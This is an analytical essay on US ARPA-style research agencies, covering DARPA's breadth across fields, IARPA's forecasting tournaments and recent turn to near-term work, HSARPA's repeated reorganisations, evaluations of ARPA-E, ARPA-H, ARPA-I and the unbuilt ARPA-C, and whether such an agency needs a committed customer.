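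Her account is detailed, but it is based on a single DARPA office. Both technologies from the 1990s had already reached mainstream chip production when she studied them, and connections that led nowhere might have had a similar history. Many of her interviewees had run the programmes or received DARPA funding. She also did not compare these technologies with similar ones backed by another funder. IBM was studying silicon–germanium before the manager rang, so DARPA may only have speeded up work already under way.

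The study provides even less evidence about breadth, because nearly everyone in the silicon–germanium story specialized in chip materials or a closely related subject. The manager could connect them because he knew enough about semiconductors to see that separate groups were pursuing the same effect. An agency that worked only on semiconductors could have hired the same person. Showing that breadth helps would require cases where a manager carried an idea between distant fields because the same agency covered both.

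### IARPA and its 18 users

IARPA applied DARPA's methods for a smaller and more secretive user, the intelligence agencies. They already had a funder modelled on DARPA, the Advanced Research and Development Activity, which started in 1998 and became the Disruptive Technology Office in 2006. In late 2007 the government folded that office into IARPA, along with research units from the CIA and from the agency that analyses satellite images. Lisa Porter, who became IARPA's director in 2008, had been a DARPA programme manager and reproduced what she saw as DARPA's strengths.

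Bonvillian reports in *IARPA* that the agency had about 25 programme managers, a quarter of DARPA's number, and ran its programmes in much the same way. Much of his information came from Matheny, then IARPA's director, so the chapter and Matheny's later interview are not independent accounts.

IARPA works for the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community, and Matheny explained why it funds so many fields by going through the steps of their work. The agencies collect information mostly in the form of electrons or photons, which requires physics and electrical engineering. They need chemistry to detect signs that biology is being misused. Analysts rely on statistics, computer science and machine learning. People still make most of the decisions, so IARPA had more room than other ARPA-type agencies to fund research on psychology and human judgement. Protecting the information from foreign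 spies again requires physics and engineering.

IARPA's mission therefore guides its choice of fields better than DARPA's does, since a proposal has to help with at least one of these steps, whereas DARPA's mission of preventing military surprise rules out very little. The steps still allow a wide range of fields. Eaves (2017), who interviewed Matheny for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that IARPA was best known for quantum computing and machine learning and had recently increased its spending on biotechnology.

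The intelligence community is perhaps a tenth of the size of the Defense Department, and Matheny thought its small size could expand what IARPA can usefully develop. An intelligence agency may need only one copy of a device, or five, so researchers can consider designs that cannot be mass-produced.

Most IARPA programmes require teams from several disciplines, some of which had rarely worked together before. IARPA's cybersecurity research brought in sociologists, for example, and its forecasting research combined political science with computer science. The forecasting work began with a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected predictions about world events over 20 years and found that in many cases they were not substantially better than chance.

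IARPA ran tournaments in which rival methods predicted the same real events, and large groups often beat individual experts. The mathematics is simple. Suppose that n people each estimate a quantity, that they share a systematic bias b, and that each makes an independent random error with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of their average is:

b² + s² ÷ n

If b is 5 percentage points and s is 20, a single forecaster's typical error is about 21 points, and the average of a hundred forecasters is typically off by about 5. Adding more people hardly helps after that, because averaging cannot remove a bias they all share. This is why Matheny wanted forecasters with different sources of information and different ways of thinking. Averaging a group of people with consistently good records improved the results again, and worked better than relying on the single best forecaster.

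### How IARPA tests results and hands them over

Tournaments help a broad agency because they let its leaders compare methods they do not fully understand. A psychologist's method and a computer scientist's method both produce forecasts, which can be compared with what happened. Bonvillian reports that many IARPA programmes fund several teams in parallel to pursue the same goal, and that the agency spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing. The agency typically drops at least one team in each phase of a programme. ARPA-E seldom ended projects early, but a team in a tournament is easier to drop because others are still working on the same problem.

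The testers usually come from research centres with long-term government funding, which, according to Matheny, is reliable enough that they do not have to worry about irritating the government. However, he thought the agencies used testers too narrowly, asking them whether a technology works but seldom asking them to act as an enemy who has stolen it. He therefore had IARPA's managers answer extra questions when they proposed a programme, such as how soon another country could turn the technology into a weapon and whether the United States would regret having developed it.

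Handing over results is harder for IARPA than for DARPA in some ways. DARPA can pass a technology to companies that sell it to everyone, but few companies want translation software for languages of little commercial interest, so the intelligence agencies have to adopt it themselves. These agencies also lack the Defense Department's large network of laboratories and contractors. IARPA therefore involves them from the beginning, including in the pitch, the choice of proposals and the six-monthly reviews. The program manager usually draws up a handover plan with an interested agency in the second or third year.

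Matheny told Bonvillian that 70% of IARPA programmes beyond their midpoint had passed at least one technology to an intelligence agency. That would be an impressive rate for risky research, but it comes from IARPA's own director, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check. A programme also counts as soon as one agency takes one technology, however little the agency then uses it.

IARPA's forecasting research shows that a programme can produce a reliable scientific result and widely used tools without lasting adoption. From about 2009 to 2019, thousands of intelligence analysts used the tools to pool their predictions. In his November 2023 Statecraft interview, Matheny said he knew of no such effort still running in the US agencies, although the British intelligence community had started its own version, Cosmic Bazaar. He said that analysts loved the tools but managers had little motivation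 to keep them going, and that such an effort fades without senior support and a protected budget.

Secrecy also slows hiring. Most IARPA research is open, but every manager needs a high-level security clearance, which takes several months and sometimes more than a year. This is a serious delay for such a short job, and it weakens one of the main advantages of the ARPA model. An agency that regularly replaces its managers to enter new fields faces the delay each time.

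### IARPA's turn to near-term work

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told IARPA that it should now invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never matter to the intelligence agencies. Her instructions are described in the *Fact Sheet* from IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which was shrinking at the same time. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported a planned cut from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300, though these figures cover the whole office and do not show how much IARPA lost.

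Russell Miller became IARPA's director in December 2025. The priorities on IARPA's *Leadership* page include advanced sensing, microelectronics, commercial space and open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material). IARPA (2026) announced five new programmes in April, all focused on AI. They aim to extract useful information from sources such as satellite images, circuit designs, trends in language and public videos.

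IARPA also gives companies a way to sell to the intelligence agencies. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) describes a website where companies present their technologies in short videos, due to open to them on 1 August. IARPA reviews the submissions, and once a company has passed, a government customer can work with it without holding another competition. Host notes in *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (2026) that one submission can lead to contracts with several agencies. The scheme has a special focus on cybersecurity and the security of AI systems.

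The marketplace could ease one difficulty of having 18 users, because a single review can serve all of them. But it mainly helps agencies find and buy what companies offer. Working backwards from a distant technical goal, as a programme manager does, is a different job, and IARPA's leaders now have less reason to support that work.

IARPA's range may also have narrowed, since its stated priorities include neither biology nor psychology. This is weak evidence, because the list allows for other priorities and some programmes are secret. The shift to a shorter horizon is clearer, and it could move IARPA away from the young technologies that best suit the ARPA model even if the agency keeps all its fields.

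### Whether breadth caused the success

DARPA is both broad and successful, but its success may have several causes other than its breadth. It has a large budget, wide freedom in hiring and a wealthy user that can buy the results, which the economist David Mowery considers critical. Bonvillian adds that DARPA and IARPA could choose from many excellent researchers because universities, national laboratories and companies such as Bell Labs had already trained or employed them. A country that copied DARPA's range of fields without these advantages should not expect the same results.

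Size alone would produce some famous inventions. Matheny thought that a suitable problem for an ARPA-type agency has somewhere between a 5% and a 50% chance of success. Suppose that 100 managers run one programme each, that every programme has only a 5% chance, and that the programmes succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

With 25 programmes, it is 72%. The larger agency can expect five successes on average, whether it runs its programmes in one field or twenty. Breadth matters if programmes in the same field tend to fail together, for example because they all depend on a material that turns out not to work. Spreading them across fields would then make it less likely that every programme fails, but it wouldn't raise the average number of successes. Breadth would raise the average only if it gave managers better problems to choose from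 or let them combine ideas that separate agencies would have kept apart.

The ideal comparison would be a second defence agency with the same budget, user and hiring rules that worked in only one field, but none exists. DARPA's own changes are a poor substitute, because Tether changed the time horizon, the secrecy rules and who got the money all at once, while keeping many fields. One could compare DARPA's biology programmes before and after they got their own office in 2014, but DARPA opened the office because the field was already growing.

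Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the programmes. DARPA's public record has gaps, and Matheny said that some of IARPA's important successes were in classified work. The well-known cases probably leave out many forgotten failures, but they also leave out undisclosed successes, so it is hard to say whether the public record makes broad agencies look better or worse than they are.

The history shows that an agency can work in many fields for decades and still produce important technologies. A broad mission can also help an agency survive. ARPA survived the loss of its space programmes in 1960 because its instruction to prevent surprise applied equally well to missile defence and computing. An agency with a charter limited to space would have had to compete with NASA or close. But the history doesn't show whether DARPA's money achieved more across many fields than it would have achieved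 in a few. To find out, researchers would need a list of every programme, including the failures, with its fields, its cost and what the armed forces did with the results.

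## Agencies tied to one sector: homeland security, energy, health and infrastructure

Since 2002 Congress has created four agencies that borrow from DARPA's design, one each for homeland security, energy, health and infrastructure. Their records are very different. ARPA-E, the energy agency, has survived several attempts to abolish it. HSARPA, the homeland security agency, went through so many reorganisations that little of the DARPA model remained.

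### Why Congress worked one sector at a time

Most of these agencies began as a small part of a law with a larger purpose. The 2002 act that founded the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also created HSARPA. Congress authorised ARPA-E in a 2007 law on American competitiveness, after *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a National Academies report, called for a DARPA-like agency within the Department of Energy, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. One section of the 2021 infrastructure law created ARPA-I, and ARPA-H received its first money in the government spending law of March 2022. Adding an agency to a department that lawmakers were already dealing with was easier than negotiating a new body outside any department.

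The budget process also favours agencies tied to one sector. Congress divides its annual spending among twelve bills, each written by its own subcommittee. ARPA-E gets its money from the bill for energy and water, ARPA-H from the one for labour, health and education, and ARPA-I from the one for transport and housing. Other committees write the laws that set each department's purposes, and a department may spend money only on purposes Congress has approved. A general civilian agency would need one subcommittee to pay for research that mostly benefited other subcommittees' areas. These incentives explain well why the agencies are tied to single sectors, but lawmakers may never have seriously compared that design with a general agency.

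Congress once supported a broader program, the Advanced Technology Program in the Department of Commerce, which shared the cost of risky research with companies in many industries. Azoulay and colleagues count it among the bodies that DARPA inspired, but it largely let the companies choose the problems, so it was closer to a general innovation agency than to DARPA. Opponents called it corporate welfare, and its defenders probably found that charge harder to answer because they couldn't point to a sector's mission. The 2007 law that created ARPA-E also abolished the program.

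### HSARPA: a DARPA in name

HSARPA's legal remit is broad. The statute, reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers research on detecting, preventing, responding to and recovering from threats to the country, "particularly acts of terrorism". The agency's tasks include promoting revolutionary changes in technology, testing and deploying equipment, and speeding up prototyping. In 2015 Congress added technology for investigating child exploitation. The law does not rank these tasks, which suit different kinds of manager.

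The law gave HSARPA some of DARPA's freedom, including special hiring rules and the power to appoint people for terms of up to five years. Congress also authorised a $500 million fund for fiscal year 2003, though a separate law had to provide the money. The important difference from DARPA was the chain of command. HSARPA's director reports to the under secretary who runs the department's Science and Technology Directorate and who could reorganise the agency at will.

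In 2016 HSARPA's programme managers covered border and maritime security, chemical and biological defence, cybersecurity, explosives and infrastructure protection, according to DHS's *HSARPA Program Managers*. One manager's entry included tunnel detection, counterfeit goods, invasive species and the forensic use of pollen. That is a very wide range for one person, and it looks more like a collection of requests from border officers than a programme aimed at one technical goal.

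HSARPA's first leaders did not expect it to resemble DARPA for some years. In Government Executive's *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision* (2004), HSARPA's director, David Bolka, called its name "a little bit of an unfortunate title" and estimated that only about 10% of its work was comparable to DARPA's. The directorate was putting about 90% of its resources into immediate problems. Bolka expected a shift towards longer-term research in perhaps four or five years, when he thought he would have left. His priorities were understandable so soon after the September 11 attacks, but they left HSARPA with few ambitious projects to show when Congress began asking what it was for.

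The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (2009) reports that the directorate at first used HSARPA to manage nearly all the research it paid outsiders to do, and that most of that research was conventional and only moderately risky. Bonvillian adds that the department did not let HSARPA operate as a separate unit and that many of its early staff, who had come from DARPA, left in frustration. In 2006 the Senate Appropriations Committee called the whole directorate "a rudderless ship".

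Jay Cohen, who became under secretary that August, tried the opposite approach. He took away HSARPA's conventional work and made it a small agency for high-risk research. The Senate committee soon praised his wider reforms, but HSARPA now had very little money. The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate* (2014) gives its budget for fiscal year 2007 as $38 million, against $3.115 billion for DARPA, a ratio of 1 to 82. If DARPA had about a hundred managers at the time, as it did later, each had an average of $31 million a year, only a little less than HSARPA's entire budget.

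Risky research on that scale is likely to produce nothing for years. Suppose that $38 million a year could start one new programme annually, and that each programme had a 5% chance of success, the bottom of Matheny's range. The chance of at least one success from ten years of programmes would be:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The chance of at least one breakthrough from three years of programmes would be 14%. Under secretaries rarely stayed much longer than three years, so even if Cohen had run the agency perfectly, his successor would probably have inherited one that had produced no breakthrough.

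That successor, Tara O'Toole, put most of the directorate's research back into HSARPA in 2010, in six technical divisions. Bonvillian credits her with working to re-establish the agency. The Congressional Research Service agrees that it grew but found that it again did mostly conventional, moderate-risk research, so she seems to have restored its size more than its purpose. Her project review system used the likelihood of success as one of its criteria. A project with a 10% chance of producing $1 billion in benefits has an expected benefit of $100 million, while one with an 80% chance of producing $50 million has an expected benefit of $40 million. A reviewer who marks projects down for being unlikely to succeed may still choose the second.

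Budget cuts made long programmes even harder. In fiscal year 2012 the directorate's funding fell to its lowest level since Congress began funding the department. The directorate cut its projects from 250 to 75 in two years, partly by merging similar ones, and cancelled some multi-year programmes. When Congress was late with its spending bills and passed temporary ones, the directorate could not start new programmes. O'Toole had combined most research money into one budget line so that she could move it quickly between projects. Congress accepted this at first, over the objections of both appropriations committees, but for fiscal year 2014 it told the directorate to treat each research area as a separate line. ARPA-type agencies depend on being able to move money to whatever is working, and HSARPA could do this only to a limited extent.

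The next reorganisation largely ended the experiment. Programme managers had traditionally driven the directorate's work, but in September 2018 Defense Daily reported that William Bryan, its acting head, was switching to teams organised around customers' requests. His staff would look first for existing products that met a need. A chief scientist would oversee the work HSARPA had been doing, and Bryan said it had never had the people or resources for advanced research. He told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the directorate no longer had "the luxury of time to do traditional R&D". By March 2019, most of the work in its portfolio could be in use within three years, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2019), an audit for Congress.

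HSARPA still existed in law in June 2025, but its parent directorate had moved further away from funding outside research. That April, Washington Technology's *DHS cancels S&T grants under a new mission focus for the directorate* (2025) reported that the department had halted all the directorate's grants and cooperative agreements. The government still requested $759 million for the directorate for fiscal year 2026, $17 million more than before, with cybersecurity and AI among the priorities, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*.

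### ARPA-E: many fields within energy

ARPA-E's statute gives it narrower tasks than HSARPA's. The 2007 law sets goals for energy imports, emissions and efficiency, and directs the agency to promote advances in fundamental science, turn discoveries into technologies, and speed up work that industry is unlikely to do because of technical and financial uncertainty. This last task gives managers a reason to reject a sensible project that a company would pay for anyway. HSARPA's managers had no similar grounds for refusing requests for ordinary equipment.

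The agency had no money for its first two years. It then received $400 million from the 2009 stimulus law, and its budget for fiscal year 2011 was $180 million, which made it about the size of one DARPA office, according to Bonvillian and Van Atta, in *ARPA-E and DARPA*. It opened with a call for ideas on any energy technology and then moved to programmes with specific goals. By spring 2011 it had six, and they already covered many fields:

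- capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide from coal power stations, with methods that ranged from catalysts to membranes;
- using microbes to make liquid fuel from carbon dioxide and water, ten times as efficiently as existing biofuel production;
- doubling the range of electric cars with batteries that cost a quarter as much;
- cutting electricity consumption by up to 30% with new semiconductors and magnetic materials;
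- storing power for the grid, in the GRIDS programme;
- cooling buildings with much less energy.

A microbiologist could not judge most of the semiconductor proposals, and few battery chemists could have run the fuel programme. But many of the managers' projects would eventually involve the same power companies and energy investors, so one manager's experience of the market could help another even when their science had nothing in common.

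ARPA-E has also funded work that people would not usually call energy research. In 2016 it started ROOTS, a programme to develop crops that store more carbon in the soil. The programme fitted the agency's legal aim of reducing emissions. ARPA-E can therefore fund a wider range of work than its name suggests, at least when its leaders want to use the room the law gives them.

ARPA-E's place in the energy budget helped protect it. The first Trump administration proposed abolishing the agency in every budget from fiscal year 2018 to 2021, but Congress raised its funding instead. Lamar Alexander, a Republican who had helped commission the report that proposed ARPA-E, chaired the Senate subcommittee on energy spending in those years. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget to $200 million for fiscal year 2026, less than half of what it had been receiving.

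### What the studies of ARPA-E measured

Researchers know more about ARPA-E than about any other agency of this type because it opened its internal records to them. Congress required the National Academies to review the agency's first years, and the 2017 assessment concluded that it was not failing and did not need reform. About half of its projects had published results in scientific journals, 13% had obtained a patent and roughly a quarter had attracted further funding. These figures show that the teams were active, but they are hard to interpret without comparable figures for other funders. The reviewers thought it was too early to look for a transformation of energy markets, which can take decades.

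In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, the consultants behind the review's comparison with peer review, looked more closely at the roughly half of funded projects that average scores would have ruled out. They found that when reviewers disagreed about a proposal, managers were especially likely to fund it if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. An average can hide that enthusiasm, since scores of 5, 3 and 1 have the same mean as three scores of 3. It is unclear whether the managers chose better than a panel would have, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved with the same money.

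*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018), by Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, compares ARPA-E with the rest of the department. It covers nearly 4,000 awards that the department made to outside organisations, mainly companies and universities, between fiscal years 2009 and 2015, and the patents and papers that resulted. The odds that an award led to both a patent and a paper were at least five times as high at ARPA-E as for similar awards elsewhere in the department.

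Five times the odds is less than five times the probability. If 5% of ordinary awards produced both, the odds would be 5 to 95, and five times those odds would be 25 to 95, a probability of about 21%. That would still be a large difference, but ARPA-E deliberately works between basic science and engineering, so it attracts and selects teams that are likely to do both. The study can adjust for award size or recipient type, but hardly for how inventive the team already was.

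The most direct evidence on commercial results comes from *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues, Nature Energy, 2020). The study followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme, and other clean-energy start-ups. The ARPA-E start-ups filed clearly more patents than every other group, and about twice as many as similar clean-energy companies over the same period.

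The business results were weaker. ARPA-E's companies did better than rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups at raising venture capital, surviving, or being acquired or going public. The rejected applicants are in some ways the fairest comparison because they also sought ARPA-E funding, but ARPA-E may have rejected them for weaknesses that would have held them back anyway. With only 25 funded companies, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, its results fit the view that ARPA-E is good at helping companies invent things but has much less effect on whether those inventions sell.

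None of these studies can show that focusing on energy helped, because their comparison groups also consist of energy projects and energy companies. If ARPA-E caused the additional patents, it must have done so through something it did differently from other energy funders, such as letting managers choose projects at their discretion or managing projects more closely. Testing sector focus would require comparing ARPA-E with an agency that had similar managers and budgets but worked across several sectors, and Congress has never created such an agency.

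### ARPA-H and ARPA-I: access to the top, with and without money

ARPA-H's founders argued mainly about its independence. In 2021 President Biden proposed a $6.5 billion agency within NIH. Supporters of an independent agency worried that ARPA-H would adopt NIH's practices, especially its reliance on peer review. Congress provided $1 billion in March 2022, and the health secretary placed the agency within NIH but had its director report to him. A law passed that December confirmed this compromise and barred ARPA-H from putting its headquarters on NIH's campus. The agency could use NIH's administrative services without needing the NIH director's approval for its research.

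The same law directs ARPA-H to pursue health breakthroughs that ordinary government research and commercial activity cannot readily achieve. Its first programme, in 2023, aimed to regrow bone and cartilage in worn joints. Others seek better imaging for surgeons, transplants of whole eyes, and software that finds and repairs security flaws in hospital equipment. The software programme draws on the same expertise as HSARPA's cybersecurity work, although the two agencies serve different sectors. Its managers need to understand hospitals as well as software, because a hospital cannot switch off a ventilator to install an update.

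ARPA-H's independence from NIH did not protect it from political change. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its first director, Renee Wegrzyn, a former DARPA programme manager. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested $945 million for the agency, down from the $1.5 billion a year it had been receiving. Reporting directly to a cabinet secretary spares an agency several layers of officials, but it also leaves the agency without their protection when the government changes.

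ARPA-I has had a broad remit but little money. The 2021 infrastructure law tasked it with making transport infrastructure cheaper to build and maintain, reducing its environmental effects, moving people and goods more safely and efficiently, and protecting infrastructure from physical and digital attack. This could involve materials science, robotics, sensors and cybersecurity. Its director reports to the Secretary of Transportation, as ARPA-E's does to the Secretary of Energy. Its first appropriation, for fiscal year 2023, was $3.2 million, less than 1% of ARPA-E's budget that year. A single ARPA-E grid-storage project could receive up to $10 million, so ARPA-I had enough money to plan research programmes but not to run one of normal size.

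### Why nobody built ARPA-C

ARPA-C, the climate agency that Biden promised in his 2020 campaign, would have covered several sectors. In February 2021 the White House published an agenda for it that included carbon-neutral buildings, cheap energy storage, cleaner fuels for aircraft and ships, low-carbon steel and concrete, new refrigerants, and farming methods that keep carbon in the soil. The administration then asked Congress for $200 million to start the agency inside the Department of Energy, alongside $500 million for ARPA-E.

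Most of ARPA-C's proposed agenda overlapped with what ARPA-E was doing or could legally do. ARPA-E already funded storage, buildings and fuels, and its ROOTS program had taken it into farming. House appropriators included no money for ARPA-C in their 2022 bill and proposed a large increase for ARPA-E. The final law gave ARPA-E a smaller increase and also left out ARPA-C. In its next budget, the administration instead asked Congress to widen ARPA-E's powers so that it could do more in areas such as climate adaptation.

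The failure of ARPA-C is weak evidence against agencies that span several sectors, because Congress was rejecting an agency that covered much the same subject as ARPA-E, in the same department and the same spending bill. The proposal might have fared better if its supporters had emphasised problems that ARPA-E could not work on, such as flood defences or methane from cattle, but most of those belong to other departments and subcommittees. A cross-sector agency has to differ enough from existing bodies to justify its cost, but the more it differs, the less likely any one subcommittee is to see it as its responsibility.

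### What one sector does and does not explain

Each of the four agencies serves one sector and works across many fields, but they differ in budget and access to senior officials. The table gives each agency's budget for one early year. For HSARPA, that is the year it most resembled DARPA. ARPA-E's figure is its stimulus money, which it spent over more than one year.

| Agency | Director reports to | Budget in one early year | Examples of fields |
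|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA | an under secretary | $38 million (2007) | cybersecurity, explosives, biology |
| ARPA-E | the Secretary of Energy | $400 million (2009) | microbiology, semiconductors, battery chemistry |
| ARPA-H | the Secretary of Health and Human Services | $1 billion (2022) | tissue biology, medical imaging, cybersecurity |
| ARPA-I | the Secretary of Transportation | $3.2 million (2023) | materials, robotics, sensors (planned) |

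HSARPA shows that having a sector and obvious users does not guarantee that those users will value an agency's research. The Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the border agency were in its own department, so it was closer to its users than ARPA-E has ever been to the companies that might use its results. Yet in 2006 a House committee complained that many parts of the department doubted the value of HSARPA's parent directorate or did not know what it offered. Their needs also had little in common, since a coastguard crew and an airport screener, for example, use very little of the same equipment.

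Leadership probably made a large difference. Steven Chu, the Secretary of Energy when ARPA-E was first funded, had sat on the committee that proposed it, so the agency's director reported to someone who knew why it existed. HSARPA's director reported to several under secretaries in turn, and the Congressional Research Service notes that each had a different vision for the directorate. One used HSARPA for ordinary contracts, the next for small, risky projects and the third for ordinary research again. A programme that takes three to five years could easily outlast the plan it began under.

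ARPA-E had more independence, more money for risky work and more consistent support than HSARPA, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. HSARPA's history helps a little, because it first had a large budget without a mandate for risk, then a mandate for risk with almost no budget, and neither arrangement lasted. ARPA-I suggests that good access to a cabinet secretary cannot make up for a lack of money either. No agency in the group has had plenty of money for risky research without independence, so the cases do not show whether HSARPA could have succeeded inside its directorate if Congress had given it ten times as much.

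Belonging to one sector also ties an agency to the lawmakers who oversee that sector, and their patience varies. Lamar Alexander, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw ARPA-E's funding, wanted long-term energy research and defended the agency against his own party's president. In 2011, a House committee told HSARPA's parent directorate to prioritise "near-term, operational projects" and said the directorate had not justified the billions it had already spent. An agency that answered to several committees might have been less exposed to one committee's impatience, but it would also have been less likely to have a sponsor like Alexander.

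## Whether a research agency needs a customer

People who plan a new research agency often hear that they must choose its customer first. The advice draws on DARPA's history and leads to the best argument for keeping an agency to one sector, which has four steps:

1. The research is worth paying for only if somebody eventually uses the results.
2. People adopt a new technology only if its designers understood their needs and constraints.
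3. An agency gains that understanding by working beside one user.
4. An agency should therefore serve one user and keep to that user's sector.

HSARPA was in the same department as its users and still struggled to win them over, but it had so many other problems that we can't tell from its history whether a research agency needs a customer.

### What DARPA gets from its customer

David Mowery of the University of California, Berkeley, made a large part of this argument at a March hearing of the House Science Committee (2006) on whether to create ARPA-E. He wanted the government to spend more on energy research but doubted that DARPA's design would work for energy. He argued that an energy technology brings benefits only when people use it widely, and that the first versions tend to be expensive, unreliable and hard to operate. They improve as users learn to run them and manufacturers respond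 to their feedback.

The US military paid for this stage in semiconductors and computer hardware from the late 1940s. It paid premium prices, which let new suppliers profit early, and bought enough for them to cut costs as they gained experience. Suppliers also used military orders to improve their designs, which made the products more attractive to civilian buyers.

A simple learning curve shows what such a "lead purchaser" pays for. Engineers often assume that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time total output doubles. If the share is 20% and the first batch costs C, the nth batch costs:

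C × n^(−0.32)

Suppose that the first batch of a new device costs $1 million to make and civilian buyers will pay $400,000 for a batch. The cost per batch first falls below that price at the eighteenth batch. The first 17 batches cost about $9.3 million to make, and civilians would pay $6.8 million for them, so somebody has to cover a gap of about $2.5 million. In defence, the armed services can cover it from their equipment budgets. ARPA-E has no such partner, and Mowery thought it could not solve this problem by funding better research.

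Mowery also thought DARPA faced easier politics. It had one main client and a mission that both parties accepted, whereas energy policy had many groups of users with conflicting interests. Energy policy's goals also changed with the oil price and the government, so investors could not trust a policy to last as long as a power station. His remedies included mileage standards for cars, efficiency requirements for other products and taxes on carbon, all of which create demand for new technology regardless of who invents it.

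In a winter 2024 letter in *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (Issues in Science and Technology), a former Director of Defense Research and Engineering at the US Defense Department put more weight on knowing the customer than on the customer buying the agency's work. The former director pointed out that a new capability has to work within the customer's existing processes, systems and even culture. DARPA has several ways to learn about these. Technically trained officers work at the agency and then return to their own service, military departments pay part of the cost of some projects, and the military often tests the prototypes. It helps that DARPA and the armed services belong to the same department.

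ARPA-H and ARPA-E are further from the people who would use their results. The US health department does not run most of the country's health care, and the energy department does not sell electricity or appliances. The letter recommends that the two agencies adopt management processes and structures that make a usable result more likely, but it doesn't conclude that creating them was a mistake. It therefore supports the first two steps of the argument and leaves the last one open.

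A customer can give an agency knowledge, early orders and political protection. DARPA gets all three from the military, but another agency might get each from a different source.

### Where the argument is weak

The first step holds only if "somebody" can mean anyone. Steven Chu, who spoke at the same House Science Committee hearing on behalf of the National Academies panel that had proposed ARPA-E, said the agency's purpose was to create technologies that companies could build on, not to bring products to market. He also counted trained researchers as a benefit. Mowery agreed that universities pass on technology effectively when their graduates take jobs in industry. The results of research may thus reach people the agency never had in mind, as Engelbart's computer mouse did. But if an agency can excuse every unused prototype by saying that someone may want it in thirty years, nobody can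 tell whether it is doing well.

The second step is largely right, and sectors matter most at this step. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026) compares DARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H, IARPA, ARIA and SPRIND for the Dutch government, which is considering an agency of its own. It found that all six manage programmes in much the same way. They differ most in who decides whether to adopt a result and what evidence those people want (see table).

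| Sector | Who decides on adoption | Evidence they want |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | a sponsor in the armed forces, then the officials who buy equipment | tests in realistic conditions, reliability, fit with existing systems |
| Intelligence | an intelligence agency | independent tests on data like its own |
| Energy | electricity companies, manufacturers, lenders, regulators | cost analysis, manufacturing plans, permits, committed buyers |
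| Health | regulators, insurers, hospitals, doctors | clinical results, a route to approval and payment |

Excellent laboratory data is the wrong evidence for a battery researcher to bring to a bank, because the bank wants to know who will buy the electricity. But understanding the user is not enough. IARPA's forecasting tools suited analysts well enough that thousands used them, but they disappeared when managers had little reason to keep them.

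The third step is the weakest. DARPA's "single customer" is a group of armed services with separate budgets, and the agency exists partly because of their rivalry. Azoulay and colleagues note that after early criticism, ARPA avoided hiring programme managers from the services. Its leaders evidently saw a danger in being too close to the user. A user knows its present problems best and may ask for equipment to solve them, as HSARPA's users did. Chu pointed out that the Defense Department rarely builds anything itself, so DARPA's work reaches soldiers through defence companies. IARPA has 18 users and involves them in its programmes from the start.

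Having many possible users can even help. Suppose that twenty electricity companies each have a 10% chance of becoming the first buyer of a new battery, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them buys is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

A single customer would have to be 88% likely to buy the battery to match that. Real electricity companies face similar regulators and watch one another, so the true figure would be lower, but an agency with one customer has no other buyer to approach if that customer refuses.

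A chain of organisations that must all agree is much worse. A medical device may need a regulator to approve it, insurers to pay for it, a hospital to order it and doctors to change how they work. If each is 70% likely to agree, and again they decide independently, the chance that all four do is:

0.7^4 = 24%

ARPA-H's difficulty therefore comes more from the number of organisations that can block any one of its customers than from the number of customers. An agency can reduce this problem by talking to the regulator and the insurers before it designs the programme, but it needs people who know how both work.

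Azoulay and colleagues answer Mowery more directly. The military was once the main buyer of many of the technologies it needed, but now accounts for a very small share of demand for computers and microprocessors. DARPA still has to influence how companies develop them. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the military matters to DARPA more for its clear mission than as a customer.

This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that DARPA can work in markets where the military has little buying power, but the early orders that Mowery described helped those markets develop. It also doesn't answer the point that DARPA gains knowledge from military officers. Azoulay and colleagues themselves call the move from research to development a major challenge, especially for an agency with no public customer. Neither they nor Mowery compared programmes that had a committed buyer with similar ones that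 had none, so the disagreement rests on how they interpret DARPA's history.

The last step does not follow even if the others hold, because one user can span many sectors, as the military does. Mowery aimed his argument at ARPA-E, which has one sector but many users, so anyone who fully accepts it should reject most sector agencies as well as the general ones. A weaker argument for keeping to one sector still holds. An agency can reuse what it knows about that sector's lenders and regulators, but would have to pay people to start again in another.

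### Substitutes for a customer

The Congressional Research Service (2009) asked early on, in a report published that April, how ARPA-E would find out what its customers needed. ARPA-E's main answer is its "tech-to-market" team, which works with funded groups on moving their technology out of the laboratory and builds commercial milestones into their awards. Since 2019, ARPA-E has also used a scheme called SCALEUP to make further awards to earlier projects that have a plausible route to market. One such award, announced in 2024, helps Antora Energy start pilot production of a battery that stores heat for industrial customers.

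A team like this can supply much of the knowledge that DARPA gets from visiting officers, but it cannot place orders. There is little evidence on how well it works. In a 2017 review, the National Academies concluded that the team's programme should be "reconceptualized", and the study of ARPA-E's first start-ups found that they did no better commercially than other clean-energy companies. Those start-ups won their funding in 2010, nine years before SCALEUP began, so the study does not test whether it helps.

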